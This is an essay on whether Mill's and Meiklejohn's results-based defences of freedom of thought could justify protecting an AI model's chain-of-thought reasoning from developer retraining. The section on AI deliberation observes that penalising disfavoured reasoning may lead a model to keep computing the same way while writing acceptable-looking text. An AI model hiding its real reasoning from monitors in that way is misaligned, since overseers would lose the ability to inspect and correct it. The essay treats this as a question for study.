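# Truth-seeking and democratic self-government as reasons for freedom of thought, and whether they extend to AI

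## What free thought is and what it means to justify it by results

Freedom of thought is the freedom to form, hold and revise beliefs without punishment, manipulation or forced disclosure. Philosophers and lawyers developed the idea for human beings, but two of its classic defences rest on how free thought benefits everyone. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that it helps people find the truth. The twentieth-century American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn argued that citizens who govern themselves must be able to hear everything relevant to their decisions. Neither defence obviously requires that the thinker feel anything, which matters in practice now that there is artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a city council asks an AI model that has no feelings to assess a planned flood barrier. The model reasons step by step to the conclusion that the barrier will fail.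 Its developer, tired of complaints from councils, retrains it until it stops reasoning that way. Does anyone lose anything because of the retraining?

We have assumed that the model has no point of view, so nothing has become worse for it. But the people who live behind the barrier may have lost a warning. Whether such a loss can justify protecting the model's reasoning depends on what freedom of thought is for.

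### Thought and expression in human rights law

Article 18 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) gives everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion", including the freedom to change one's religion or belief and to manifest it in teaching, practice, worship and observance. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 1966 treaty that turned much of the Declaration into binding law, repeats the right and adds a clause on limits. States may restrict the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief by law when public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights require it. The clause contains nothing about restricting thought. O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, infer from this that unexpressed thought is protected absolutely, and they report that most scholars now agree.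 The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, says explicitly in *General comment No. 22* (1993), its official reading of the article, that states may place no limits "whatsoever" on freedom of thought, may not suspend it even in a public emergency, and may not compel anyone to reveal their thoughts.

Lawyers call this protected zone of belief and thought the forum internum, and contrast it with the forum externum, where people express what they think. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first sustained attempt within the UN to define what the forum internum protects. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, proposed four attributes: freedom from having to reveal one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, protection from their impermissible alteration, and a duty on states to create conditions in which people can think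 freely. Impermissible alteration is hard to define because people change each other's minds all the time, and ordinary persuasion is allowed. Shaheed's candidates are coercion by force or threat, direct modification of the brain's chemistry or function without consent, and manipulation, which works through a person's psychology and often exploits an imbalance of power.

One drafter of the Declaration called freedom of thought the origin of all other rights, but it has seen little use. International law does not define "thought", and Shaheed could find only one possible case in which the Human Rights Committee had considered the right when claimants invoked it. In *Freedom of Thought and Conscience and the Challenges of AI*, Pin plausibly suggests that lawyers saw no need to spell out the protection because reading or controlling a mind seemed impossible. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century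 English jurist, had written that "no temporal tribunal can search the heart". States could easily promise absolute protection for thoughts they had no way to reach. An AI developer, however, can store every word of a model's reasoning and rebuild the system that produced it.

None of this law gives rights to a machine. Article 1 of the Declaration is about "all human beings", and the later texts follow it. If AI reasoning has a claim to protection, the claim has to come from the reasons behind the law.

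### Reasons that look to results

An instrumental ground for protecting something is a reason that appeals to the good results of protecting it. In the related debate about free speech, Jones (1998), in *Freedom of speech*, lists the usual arguments as the pursuit of truth, democracy, and human dignity and wellbeing. These do not divide neatly into instrumental and non-instrumental arguments, because a single value can supply both kinds of reason, as Howard shows in the encyclopedia survey *Freedom of Speech*. A censor who hides a book from an adult treats her as unfit to make up her own mind, which is an insult whatever the results. The censor also leaves her knowing less, which is a bad result. Arguments from democracy also take both forms. Some theorists hold that free speech is part of what democracy *is*, while others hold that it helps democracy work.

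Freedom of thought can also be justified by the thinker's own dignity or autonomy. In *The Autonomous Mind*, McCarthy-Jones (2019) bases the right on mental autonomy, a person's control over their own attention, memory and reasoning. In *Freedom of Thought as a Basic Liberty*, Swaine (2018) bases it partly on the value of developing and experiencing one's own thoughts without undue influence. On these views, suppressing a thought wrongs the person who had it, even if the thought was useless to everyone else.

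The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Freedom of Speech*, which Howard's survey replaced, contains the standard objection to instrumental grounds. If the reason to protect speech is that democracy needs it, that reason does not cover speech that democracy does not need, or that damages it. Defenders reply that we should judge the rule rather than each instance, because officials who pick out the worthless opinions will make mistakes and will be tempted to include their opponents' opinions. Howard notes that for this sort of reason a sound legal right may protect more speech than the underlying moral right. The reply is a good one, but it depends on who does the picking and how often they err, which could differ between a government censoring citizens and a developer correcting software.

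In return, instrumental grounds apply to more cases. Howard gives the example of a ban on Karl Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead and probably can't be wronged. The people with the gravest complaint are living adults who might have read the book and decided for themselves what to make of it. Their complaint rests on what philosophers call a listener's interest, which is an interest in receiving ideas and information, whoever or whatever produces them. Article 19 of the Declaration also covers this interest, since freedom of expression there includes the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas". Howard also reports an example from the literature in which a state bans watching sunsets because it disapproves of the thoughts they stir. Such a ban might violate free speech even though a sunset has no author.

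### Rights held for other people's sake

The law can already protect an entity without assuming that the entity cares what happens to it. It does this through derivative rights, which are given to an entity to protect the interests of others. Business corporations are familiar holders of such rights. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, a case about family-owned companies whose owners objected on religious grounds to covering certain contraceptives in staff health insurance, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) let the companies claim religious liberty under a federal statute. The majority acknowledged that treating a company as a person is a legal fiction, and that its purpose is to protect shareholders, officers and employees. A longer extract in the Global Health and Human Rights Database includes the clearest example, which is that American constitutional law shields companies from unreasonable searches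 to protect the privacy of the people who work there. A police search of a firm's files may embarrass its staff, but it can't embarrass the firm.

European judges have reached a similar result by somewhat different reasoning. In 1990 the European Court of Human Rights held that a limited company, Autronic, could rely on freedom of expression in a dispute over receiving television programmes by aerial (the key passage is in the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human rights institute). Isiksel (2019) finds that when companies bring claims, the court often focuses less on the nature of the claimant and more on the public values at stake. A derivative right can therefore benefit the public at large, and need not benefit anyone inside the entity that holds it.

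Some months before the *Hobby Lobby* ruling, Corbin (2014), in *Corporate Religious Liberty*, argued that the device does not work for every right. Corbin held that whether a corporation has a right depends on what the clause is meant to protect, not on whether corporations are "persons". Religious liberty, Corbin argued, protects the conscience of human beings, so the reasons for giving companies free speech do not carry over to it. Corbin also warned that the new right would benefit employers at the expense of their employees. The Court ruled the other way, but what a right is meant to protect is still the right question to ask about AI. A legislature could protect the flood analysis for the residents' sake without deciding whether the model is a person. That protection would extend only as far as the residents' interest in it, and they might prefer that somebody inspect and correct the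 model. Corbin's worry about employers also applies to AI, because a right nominally held by a model could in practice serve the company that owns it.

### What AI deliberation is

AI deliberation is the processing by which an AI system weighs considerations before it answers or acts, whether or not that processing is written out. The term describes a function and does not imply that the system does or doesn't have experiences.

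The systems in question are mostly large language models. Such a model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and computes which fragment should come next. For each fragment, the network produces many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. It then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs again. A reasoning model is a language model whose developer has trained it to write out step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. In the flood case, the chain might contain the expected water level, an estimate of the pressure on the wall, a note that the survey used old rainfall figures, and a restarted calculation. Each line becomes input for the next, so the text serves as scratch paper as well as a record.

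A model's chain of thought is an incomplete record of how it reaches an answer. The computation happens in the activations, and the model can favour an answer for reasons that never appear in the chain of thought. Researchers can examine activations directly, but activations are numbers, which are much harder to interpret than English.

Training shapes both layers. A developer first trains the network to predict enormous amounts of text, then usually applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Because one set of weights produces both the activations and the written text, any score that changes the weights can change both. What the score depends on makes a great difference, however. Write R for the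 score on the final answer and P for the amount of disfavoured content in the chain of thought. The developer can then reward

R − λP

where λ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. With λ at zero, the training favours whatever reasoning tends to end in good answers. With λ above zero, it also favours reasoning that *reads* acceptably. A model could satisfy that demand by computing differently, or by computing as before and writing something else, and only experiments can settle which of these happens.

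Is a chain of thought a form of thought or a form of expression? The distinction is unsettled even for humans. O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that the legal distinction between thought and speech fits psychology badly, because some speech creates a thought in the moment of speaking rather than reporting one already formed. McCarthy-Jones would extend absolute protection to diaries and internet searches because people think with them, while Shaheed warns that this would cause problems, including in the justice system. For a reasoning model, it is sensible to classify text by its function. The chain of thought feeds the computation that produces the answer, so it counts as thought, and the answer the model gives the council counts as expression. The chain is harder to classify when a company shows it to customers.

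### Reading, penalising and restricting

A developer can interfere with a model's deliberation in several ways, and arguments about AI and free thought go wrong when they treat these as the same. *Reading* means inspecting a system's reasoning or internal states without changing them, as when an engineer opens the log of the flood analysis. The human counterpart is forced disclosure of thoughts, which the Human Rights Committee rules out entirely.

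*Penalising reasoning* means training a model with a score that depends on what its reasoning says, so that some thoughts are discouraged. It belongs with more direct forms of alteration, such as editing the weights or activations by hand. Shaheed lists punishment and alteration as separate attributes, and for people they are separate, since a state can imprison a dissident without changing her beliefs. In training, however, a low score takes effect by changing the weights, so no one undergoes the penalty before the change and could resent or resist it.

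*Restricting what the system may say* affects its output but not its deliberation, as when a filter stops the verdict on the barrier from reaching the council. This corresponds to the forum externum, where even humans have only qualified protection. Some practices are harder to classify. A developer who trains a model to decline questions about public works is trying to change its answers, but the training changes the same weights that produce its reasoning.

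Human rights law forbids states, without exception, to force people to reveal their thoughts or to punish them for their thoughts. If we defend free thought by its results, we have no reason to treat the two alike when their results differ. Reading the flood analysis deprives the residents of nothing and may be how they learn of it. A filter keeps the analysis from the council but leaves a copy that an auditor could find. Penalising the reasoning can mean that nobody ever writes the analysis down.

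### Testing an argument's premises

People disagree about whether any existing AI system has experiences, but we can examine arguments for free thought without settling that question. We can write out an argument's premises, suppose that the thinker has no inner experience (no sensations, no feelings, nothing that it is like to be that thinker), and ask which premises would then be false.

The argument against banning *Capital* illustrates this procedure. It has three premises: adults have an interest in making up their own minds, reading the book would serve that interest, and the state has removed the book because it dislikes the ideas in it. None of these premises is about Marx's inner life. The premises about readers would still hold if a developer had removed the flood analysis, though a private firm's duties to the public may be weaker than a government's.

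Swaine's appeal to the value of experiencing one's own thoughts fails for a thinker that experiences nothing. The argument from mental autonomy is less clear-cut. McCarthy-Jones treats mental autonomy as an ability to control one's own mental functions, and a system might have some such ability without any experience. But the further premise, that whoever has this ability deserves respect because of it, may depend on experience without mentioning it. Each premise therefore needs separate examination, because a label like "autonomy" can cover several claims, only some of which apply to a thinker without experience.

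An argument can pass the test because it doesn't depend on the thinker having feelings, and still fail for AI because another premise is false. For example, the residents behind the barrier lost something only if the model's reasoning was sound, or at least worth checking, and would have reached someone who could act on it.

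## Mill's argument that free thought helps people discover the truth

The second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument for free thought based on its results. Mill was a utilitarian, so he judged actions and rules by what they contribute to happiness. In the first chapter, he gives up any support from "abstract right" and appeals only to utility, understood broadly as the lasting interests of human beings as creatures capable of progress. He must therefore defend a dissenter on the ground that other people need her opinion, rather than that it belongs to her. Silencing an opinion is "robbing the human race", he writes, including people not yet born, and those who reject the opinion lose even more than those who hold it.

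### True, false and partly true opinions

Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, presents Mill's chapter as an argument by cases. Any opinion that somebody wants to suppress is true, false or partly true, and suppressing it does damage in each case, so nobody should suppress the discussion of any opinion.

If a suppressed opinion is true, people lose the chance to exchange an error for a truth. Mill uses historical examples to show that even sensible authorities can suppress true opinions. The Athenian court that condemned Socrates for impiety and corrupting the young honestly believed him guilty. The Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill considered wiser and kinder than almost any Christian ruler after him, persecuted Christians because he thought their religion would dissolve the ties that held society together. Intelligence, honesty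 and good intentions didn't prevent these mistakes, so modern officials can't rely on them to prevent others.

Mill thinks partly true opinions are the most common kind. Popular opinions usually contain some of the truth in an exaggerated form, and dissenting opinions often contain a piece that the popular ones lack. His example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked civilisation in the eighteenth century, when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill thinks the admirers were nearer the truth on the whole, but that Rousseau saw how much artificial society weakens and corrupts people, which they had missed. A censor who judged each opinion simply true or false and removed the false ones would have removed this truth along with Rousseau's errors.

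Mill argues that even a wholly false opinion is worth hearing, because people who never meet an objection come to hold the truth as "dead dogma". They forget the grounds of their belief and eventually its meaning. His evidence is the Christians of his day, who sincerely said that the poor are blessed and that one should give away one's goods, but in practice did what their neighbours did. Mill admits an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side and a student can understand a theorem without meeting anyone who denies it. He also expects many other disputes to end as knowledge grows. He welcomes that, but thinks teachers will then have to supply opposition artificially.

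### The assumption of infallibility

"All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," Mill writes, and he then states the obvious objection. Governments rely on fallible judgment when they impose taxes and fight wars, and some of these decisions turn out to be mistakes, but nobody concludes that governments should never tax or fight. An objector could therefore ask why suppressing a doctrine they think dangerous is any different.

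Mill answers that we can act on an opinion without forbidding others to refute it. A medicines regulator, for example, can approve a drug on the evidence of several trials, knowing that trials sometimes mislead. But if it then forbids further trials of the drug, it takes away people's means of finding out whether the approval was a mistake. Mill thinks we are justified in trusting an opinion only if people have been free to refute it and have failed, so censors who forbid refutation remove their own justification for trusting the opinion.

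Mill objects to censors deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not to anyone feeling certain. James Fitzjames Stephen, an early critic quoted in Joshi's *The Censor's Burden*, replied in 1874 that a government can silence an opinion without claiming that it is false. It might do so because the opinion is true, or because discussing it would be undesirable. Mill had already answered most of this. The usefulness of an opinion "is itself matter of opinion", he says, and needs open discussion as much as its truth does. He also rejects letting people argue that a doctrine is harmless but not that it is true, because a belief's truth bears on its usefulness. His answer doesn't cover a ruler who hides a truth simply to stay in power, but such a ruler isn't offering a justification.

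### Why Mill joins thought to discussion

Mill separates thought from expression less sharply than human rights law does. He places liberty of thought in "the inward domain of consciousness", which mainly concerns the person herself, and concedes that publishing an opinion concerns other people. But he calls the freedom to publish "practically inseparable" from the freedom to think, because it is almost as important and rests largely on the same reasons.

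Mill claims that freedom of thought is practically inseparable from freedom of expression, even though people can hold opinions silently. In *A Defense of Mill's Argument for the "Practical Inseparability" of the Liberties*, Jacobson argues that Mill means free thought does people little good without free expression. Much of the value of free thought lies in knowledge, which requires beliefs that we can justify. Private reflection rarely justifies a belief on a disputed subject, because people drift towards their friends' opinions and notice evidence for what they already think. They need other people to give the best arguments against them, and other people won't do so if they face punishment or disgrace for it. Relying on experts doesn't solve the problem, because experts are also swayed by their friends and favourite theories. Jacobson sets out what would have to be true of human beings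 for Mill to be right, without trying to prove it, and remarks that it is "not so unlikely".

In *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, Blasi (2024) reads Mill as defending free expression because we often need to express an opinion to find out whether we really hold it, and because putting it to others helps to settle its final form.

Restricting speech also damages thought directly. Mill believes that a ban on heresy hurts heretics less than it hurts everyone else, and that it does the most damage to able but timid people. They have learned which conclusions bring trouble, so they won't follow a line of thought that might end somewhere irreligious or immoral. The ban therefore limits their thinking without anyone having to read their minds. This passage bears more directly on thought, as opposed to speech, than any other in the chapter.

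Jacobson reads Mill as an absolutist, for whom nobody may suppress an opinion because it is false, immoral or even harmful. Mill does allow the law to punish someone who tells an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor, although a newspaper may print the same opinion. Jacobson argues that the speaker outside the house is inciting a riot, an act that happens to use words, so the law can punish him without making an exception for harmful opinions.

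Macleod reads the chapter more modestly, as considering only what discussion does for knowledge. If knowledge were all that counted, we could defend experimenting on human beings in the same way. Elsewhere, Mill wrote that rules of conduct always have exceptions, and he opposed letting newspapers expose people's private misconduct even when the reports were true. Macleod's reading fits those remarks better, though it is hard to infer from the tone of chapter 2.

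### Whether the premises need a thinker who feels

Most of Mill's argument applies even to a source without feelings. His arguments against suppressing true and partly true opinions require only a source of opinions that might be true and an audience able to examine them. Whether Socrates was right about virtue doesn't depend on whether he had feelings. Macleod argues that "discussion", in Mill's sense, consists of statements that can be true or false. "The barrier will fail in a severe flood" is such a statement whether a person or an AI produces it.

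The dead-dogma argument requires the listener, not the speaker, to understand what she believes. If an AI model argues for a mistaken view of flood defences, an engineer who works out why it is mistaken will understand flood defences better. If two programs exchange objections that no person ever reads, the exchange doesn't deepen anyone's understanding of their beliefs, although the programs might still find a truth that somebody later uses.

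Mill seems to require sincerity when he says that people must hear objections from those "who actually believe them", and not only from teachers who state the other side in order to refute it. His reason is that believers defend a view in earnest and make the best case for it. But he also says that if an important truth has no opponents, we must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He praises Socrates' dialogues as a "contrivance" for making people face difficulties in their own opinions. Belief therefore matters to Mill because it leads people to argue well. A model that argues well for something it doesn't believe would serve his purpose, unlike a sincere person who argues badly.

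Mill also argues that whatever reliability human judgment has comes entirely from people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. This too is an ability of a thinker, and a system without subjective experience might have it. A source that never corrects itself could still give its audience something to examine, but it wouldn't earn the trust that Mill gives to a person who has listened to every critic.

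Other ideas in *On Liberty* do depend on an inner life. A liberty located in the inward domain of consciousness protects nothing in a system without consciousness. Blasi reports that some scholars, including Alan Ryan, think Mill values freedom partly as an ingredient of happiness. That reason wouldn't apply to an unfeeling system, which can't be happy. The passage about timid thinkers is harder to classify. An unfeeling model can't fear a conclusion, but if training discouraged the same lines of thought that fear discourages in people, the public would lose the same discoveries.

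### Adding up the costs of a ban

Mill's three cases show at most that suppression always costs something. They don't show that it always costs too much, and a small calculation makes the gap visible. Suppose an official is deciding whether to ban a pamphlet claiming that the town's water is poisonous. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, and V the value of hearing it if it is true. If it is false, the pamphlet does harm H, because people stop drinking safe water. It also brings a benefit D, because the water company has to publish its tests and residents learn why the water is safe. Compared with a ban, allowing the pamphlet is worth

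pV + (1 − p)(D − H)

so a ban pays only if

(1 − p)(H − D) > pV

Suppose the official sets p at 0.05, V at 100 and D at 2. If H is 5, the left side is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and the right side is 5, so she should allow the pamphlet. If H is 10, the left side is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, which is more than 5, so she should ban it. Banning becomes the better choice once H is above about 7.3.

Mill would dispute nearly every number. He calls the benefit of seeing truth collide with error "almost as great" as that of gaining a new truth. If we take him literally and set D at 90, H has to exceed about 95 for a ban to be worthwhile. A D of 90 seems far too high for a false pamphlet about water, and Mill's exception for mathematics implies that D varies widely between subjects.

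Mill has a better case against the official's figure for p, 0.05, which is only her opinion. With D back at 2 and H at 10, the ban is no longer justified once p passes about 0.074. If she should have said 0.08, she has banned a pamphlet she ought to have allowed. Its readers might have tested the water and told her that her figure was too low. Her figure for H is also an opinion, and people can't easily correct it if they can't discuss the pamphlet.

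The formula also omits partly true pamphlets, such as one that is wrong about the town but right about one well. It doesn't count the people who see what happened to the pamphleteer and decide not to test anything themselves. If discouraging them does more than 2.6 units of harm, the ban is no longer worthwhile even when H is 10.

Jacobson thinks Mill would refuse to decide individual cases in this way. He reads Mill as a rule utilitarian, someone who chooses rules by their consequences and then follows them without recalculating each time. Blasi agrees that Mill argues about general categories in chapter 2, and thinks this explains why Mill says so little there about the harm that discussion can do. Mill apparently thought the benefits so clearly outweighed the harms that he didn't need to work out the comparison. But if rules are chosen by their consequences, a rule against all bans must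 still have better consequences than a rule allowing a few well-defined ones, and Mill never compares the two in detail.

### A model of how groups find the truth

The water example has one official and one pamphlet, but most inquiry involves many people who learn from each other. Philosophers of science have simulated this process using a framework that the economists Bala and Goyal developed in 1998. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used it to ask how widely scientists should share their results.

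*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a standard version, in which each simulated scientist repeatedly chooses between two options. We can think of them as treatments for a disease. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists don't know that. Each round has three steps:

1. Every scientist gives a batch of patients whichever treatment she currently expects to work better.
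2. She sees her own results and the results of the colleagues with whom she has a link.
3. She updates her estimates on all of those results, and the next round begins.

Over time the group tends to settle on one treatment, and it can settle on the wrong one. Suppose everybody knows that A works half the time, and one scientist starts with the opinion of B she would have if she had seen it succeed 11 times and fail 10 times. She expects B to work 11 times in 21, or 52% of the time, so she tries it on ten patients. Only four recover. Her estimate falls to 15 in 31, or 48%, so she switches to A and produces no more evidence about B. If B is actually better, with a true success rate of 51%, four or fewer patients in ten will still recover about 35% of the time.

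If all the scientists in a group see each other's results, an unlucky early run can lead them all to give up B at once. If the group has fewer links, only some of them see those results, and the others may keep testing B long enough to discover its advantage. Zollman found that, in some contexts, a community is more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results. He also found a robust trade-off in which more reliable communities took longer to reach the correct conclusion.

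Later work has found the result to be more limited. *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that having fewer links helps only for some values of the model's settings, and it calls reducing links "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) also found the benefit to be limited. In 10,000 simulations of each type of network, groups reached a wrong consensus only when everyone was linked to everyone else, and even then only in isolated cases on the harder problems. *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (Zollman, 2012) used two further models to show that more contact between people who disagree can help them reach the truth but doesn't always do so.

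These results partly support Mill. He thought that people need dissent, and in the model a group can agree too soon. But the remedy in Zollman's version is less communication, which Mill never recommends. The model more firmly supports the claim that someone has to be free to go on testing an option that others have rejected, and this result doesn't depend on any particular settings. If an authority forbids everyone to test B, the group gets no new evidence about B, so if it is wrong about B, it stays wrong.

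The simulated scientists are only estimates and a rule for updating them, so the mechanism doesn't depend on anyone having experiences. It does require group members to have seen and tried different things, which would be a problem if many AI systems made the same mistakes. The simple version also assumes that scientists accept each other's results. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) notes that real scientists sometimes stop trusting colleagues' evidence, as in disputes over Lyme disease.

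### Whether truth wins in open debate

Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, and listed religious reformers whom persecution had defeated before Luther. He thought that people are no keener on truth than on error, and that truth's one real advantage is that people tend to rediscover it, until it reappears at a favorable time and survives. He was more hopeful about open debate, though even there he expected partisans to hold on to their views and calmer bystanders to learn something.

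Critics think this is still too hopeful. Frederick Schauer, in *Free Speech: A Philosophical Enquiry* (1982), pointed out that whether open debate favours truth is a factual question, and that falsehood has often prevailed. Alvin Goldman and James Cox, in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), attacked the popular comparison between open debate and a free market. Competition gives customers more of what they want, so if they prefer comforting stories to accurate ones, it will supply comforting stories. Brian Leiter, in *The Case Against Free Speech* (2016), observed that courts restrict what jurors may hear partly to get at the truth, and that we generally approve.

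Macleod distinguishes the claim that free discussion guarantees knowledge from the claims Mill makes, which are sometimes that it is necessary for knowledge and sometimes that it makes knowledge more likely. This distinction helps Mill against Schauer and against Goldman and Cox, since Mill knew that false beliefs can flourish where discussion is free. Suppose people reach the truth in 60% of open debates, and in 40% of debates where an authority decides what they may hear. Open debate is then the better arrangement, even though it often fails. But this defence works only if open debate does better than the alternative, and in Leiter's example of the courts it seems not to.

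### What a censor has to foresee

Joshi answers these doubts by examining the best possible censor, one who reasons well, has no bias and has all the evidence anyone could expect her to have at the time, but is neither omniscient nor infallible. He argues that even this censor will rarely have enough evidence to justify a general ban on arguments against a claim, however foolish the public she protects.

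Even if a censor knows that a claim is true, that isn't enough to justify censorship. Suppose you know that you are meeting a friend at a restaurant tonight. That is a good reason to drive there, but not to ignore your messages, since people are sometimes wrong about what they think they know. A censor does something worse than ignoring her own messages, because she prevents other people from receiving theirs.

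The American philosopher David Lewis imagined an inquisitor who takes Mill's advice and debates heretics with an open mind, remains unconvinced, and then burns them. The puzzle is what he has done wrong by Mill's standards. Nishi Shah answers that nobody is justified in a belief unless she stays open to new evidence, so the burning shows that the inquisitor wasn't justified. Joshi shows that the case against the inquisitor doesn't need such a demanding view of justification. Even if the inquisitor's belief was justified when he burned the heretics, it becomes less justified over time, because new evidence may turn up and he has made sure he won't hear about it.

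Newton's physics had excellent evidence behind it in 1859. If censors had banned all challenges to it that year, physicists would have had little incentive to look for results they couldn't publish, and Einstein's general theory of relativity might never have reached us. People living under the ban today would have less reason to trust Newton than the Victorians had, because there might be contrary evidence that nobody could have told them about. The ban on the water pamphlet has the same weakness. The official shouldn't keep p at 0.05 for years while nobody may report on the water, and the ban is no longer worthwhile once p reaches 0.074.

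A censor who wants to protect people from false conclusions must also be right that people would draw those conclusions. Joshi cites psychological research suggesting that people check claims against what they already believe and are harder to fool than censors assume. When technical evidence might mislead lay people, experts can often warn them in advance, which does less damage than suppression. But people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly, so a warning may come too late.

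Censors who appeal to harm also have to consider future effects. A lie that helps a country in wartime may hurt it in peacetime, so somebody has to keep checking whether the lie is still useful, which is difficult when nobody is allowed to call it a lie.

Joshi doesn't conclude that censorship is always wrong. A ban is easier to justify when its effects are local, when the censor's evidence is far better than everyone else's, or when the subject hardly matters. For example, a teacher can cut short a seven-year-old's theory of subtraction without hindering mathematical discovery. Courtroom rules seem defensible for a similar reason, because they bind one jury for one trial, and other people can usually go on discussing what the jury didn't hear. This partly answers Leiter. A permanent, society-wide ban on an open scientific question meets none of these conditions. By the same standard, retraining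 one council's flood model would be easier to defend than retraining a model that thousands of councils rely on.

### Mill's factual assumptions after digital media

Mill's argument depends on how people communicate, which has changed since 1859. In his review, Blasi asks which of Mill's ideas still hold given digital technology. His answer is mostly favourable to Mill, although the changes he lists are discouraging.

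Ideas now spread faster and in much greater volume, so speakers compete harder for attention and exaggerate to get it. Readers can choose sources that agree with them, whereas Mill's contemporaries had fewer sources of news and often had to take in accounts that went against their opinions. Publishers once filtered what reached the public. They had faults, but their motives conflicted less with improving readers' understanding than do the motives of companies that rank material by clicks. It has also become easier to speak anonymously, to harass a speaker on a huge scale, and to produce so much noise that nobody hears her, instead of refuting her. A speaker with dangerous aims can now do damage by persuading only a tiny fraction of a very large audience.

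Blasi thinks Mill's concern with private power is still just as relevant. Mill feared social pressure more than the police, and the owners of a large social media platform can now shape public opinion at least as much as a legislature can. But Mill also wanted public opinion to condemn dishonest and abusive ways of arguing, whichever side used them, and Blasi infers that a platform's efforts against disinformation can be consistent with *On Liberty*. On this reading, deliberate disinformation and harassment are not part of the "thought and discussion" that Mill wanted to protect absolutely.

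That reply doesn't cover flooding and distraction, because honest opinions can do both if there are enough of them. Mill hoped that a free society would produce people of strong and independent character, and Blasi thinks their resistance is probably the only remedy consistent with Mill's argument. He adds that open minds matter most when they are hardest to keep. That may be true, but it gives us no reason to expect people to keep them, and Blasi himself says the new technology makes this harder. He also reports benefits, since new voices can find large audiences and anyone can look up far more than before.

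Mill defended free discussion in *On Liberty* even though he had complained in 1836 that the public "reads too much and too quickly to read well". But his argument depends on both a supply of opinions and an audience with the time and the will to weigh them. An AI system that can write a thousand plausible arguments in an hour adds to the supply but leaves people less time for each one.

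## Meiklejohn's argument that citizens who govern themselves must hear everything relevant

Mill wanted people to weigh every opinion, but he said little about how a busy public could find the time. Meiklejohn, who had run a college, started from the needs of the audience. In *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948), he asked what Americans had agreed to when they adopted the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech". The question was pressing because the Federal Bureau of Investigation was listing people by their opinions, and the Attorney General had barred certain foreign visitors from discussing public policy during their stay.

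Meiklejohn mainly criticized a legal test that Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court in 1919, when it upheld the convictions of people who had mailed drafted men leaflets opposing conscription. Under that test, the government may punish words that create "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress has a right to prevent. Meiklejohn pointed out that members of Congress had also attacked conscription, far more effectively than any leaflet, yet the Constitution gives them complete immunity for what they say in debate. Nobody wants to suspend that immunity in a crisis, because legislators who feared prosecution couldn't do their work. Legislators are only the voters' agents, so Meiklejohn concluded that voters need the same immunity when they discuss public policy.

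### A meeting with a moderator

Meiklejohn's model of self-government is the traditional American town meeting, where residents discuss and vote on roads, schools and other local business. The meeting can't begin until a moderator restricts speech by calling for order. The moderator then enforces rules that the residents have accepted: one person speaks at a time, speakers keep to the question, and anyone who becomes abusive may have to stop or, in the last resort, leave. If twenty residents have formed a party and one of them has read out their shared argument, the other nineteen can't each insist on reading it again, because the residents are there to get business done. Meiklejohn writes that what matters is that "everything worth saying shall be said", which doesn't require everyone to speak.

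Suppose the council puts its flood barrier to a town meeting. The moderator can give the barrier's critics ten minutes and stop them when the time is up. She can't stop them because she thinks they are wrong, or because they might frighten people into selling their houses. The argument behind this rule has four premises:

1. The residents have agreed to decide public questions themselves, by voting.
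2. They vote more wisely when they understand the question.
3. They understand it less well if they haven't heard a fact, opinion, doubt or criticism that bears on it.
4. If somebody else screens out views that seem false or dangerous, that person makes a judgment that the residents had agreed to make themselves.

Meiklejohn concludes that nobody may keep a view from citizens on the ground that it is false or dangerous. His claims about wise voting appeal to results, but his objection to screening views is about who has authority, which explains why he allows no exceptions. A censor with excellent judgment might improve a town's decisions, but the residents would no longer be governing themselves.

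Meiklejohn has less to prove than Mill, because he thought the First Amendment was mainly for sharing truth people had already found and only secondarily for finding new truth. In a later article, *The First Amendment Is an Absolute* (1961), he denied ever sharing the poet John Milton's faith that truth is sure to beat error in a fair fight. Evidence that falsehood often wins therefore weakens his argument less than Mill's, but it does weaken it. If false alarms about the barrier confuse residents more than the rebuttals help them, hearing more will make them vote worse, and only the point about authority still supports the rule.

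Meiklejohn accepted that his argument does not apply to people who live under somebody else's control, because it rests on an agreement to govern by voting. In 1944, General Eisenhower ordered German teachers under Allied occupation not to glorify militarism or defend Nazism. Meiklejohn called such rules "utterly intolerable" for American teachers, but said that the Germans had no political right to object while they weren't governing themselves. He made the same point about soldiers, prisoners and patients in asylums, though he softened it for soldiers who are also citizens.

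### Public speech and private speech

If free speech exists for the sake of self-government, speech that has nothing to do with governing needs another basis for protection. Meiklejohn therefore distinguished public speech, which bears on questions that voters have to decide, from private speech, which serves the speaker's own advantage. In his view, the First Amendment absolutely protects public speech, such as that of a citizen planning for the general welfare. Private speech, such as a merchant's advertising or a lobbyist's work for a paying client, falls under the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take away life, liberty or property with due process of law.

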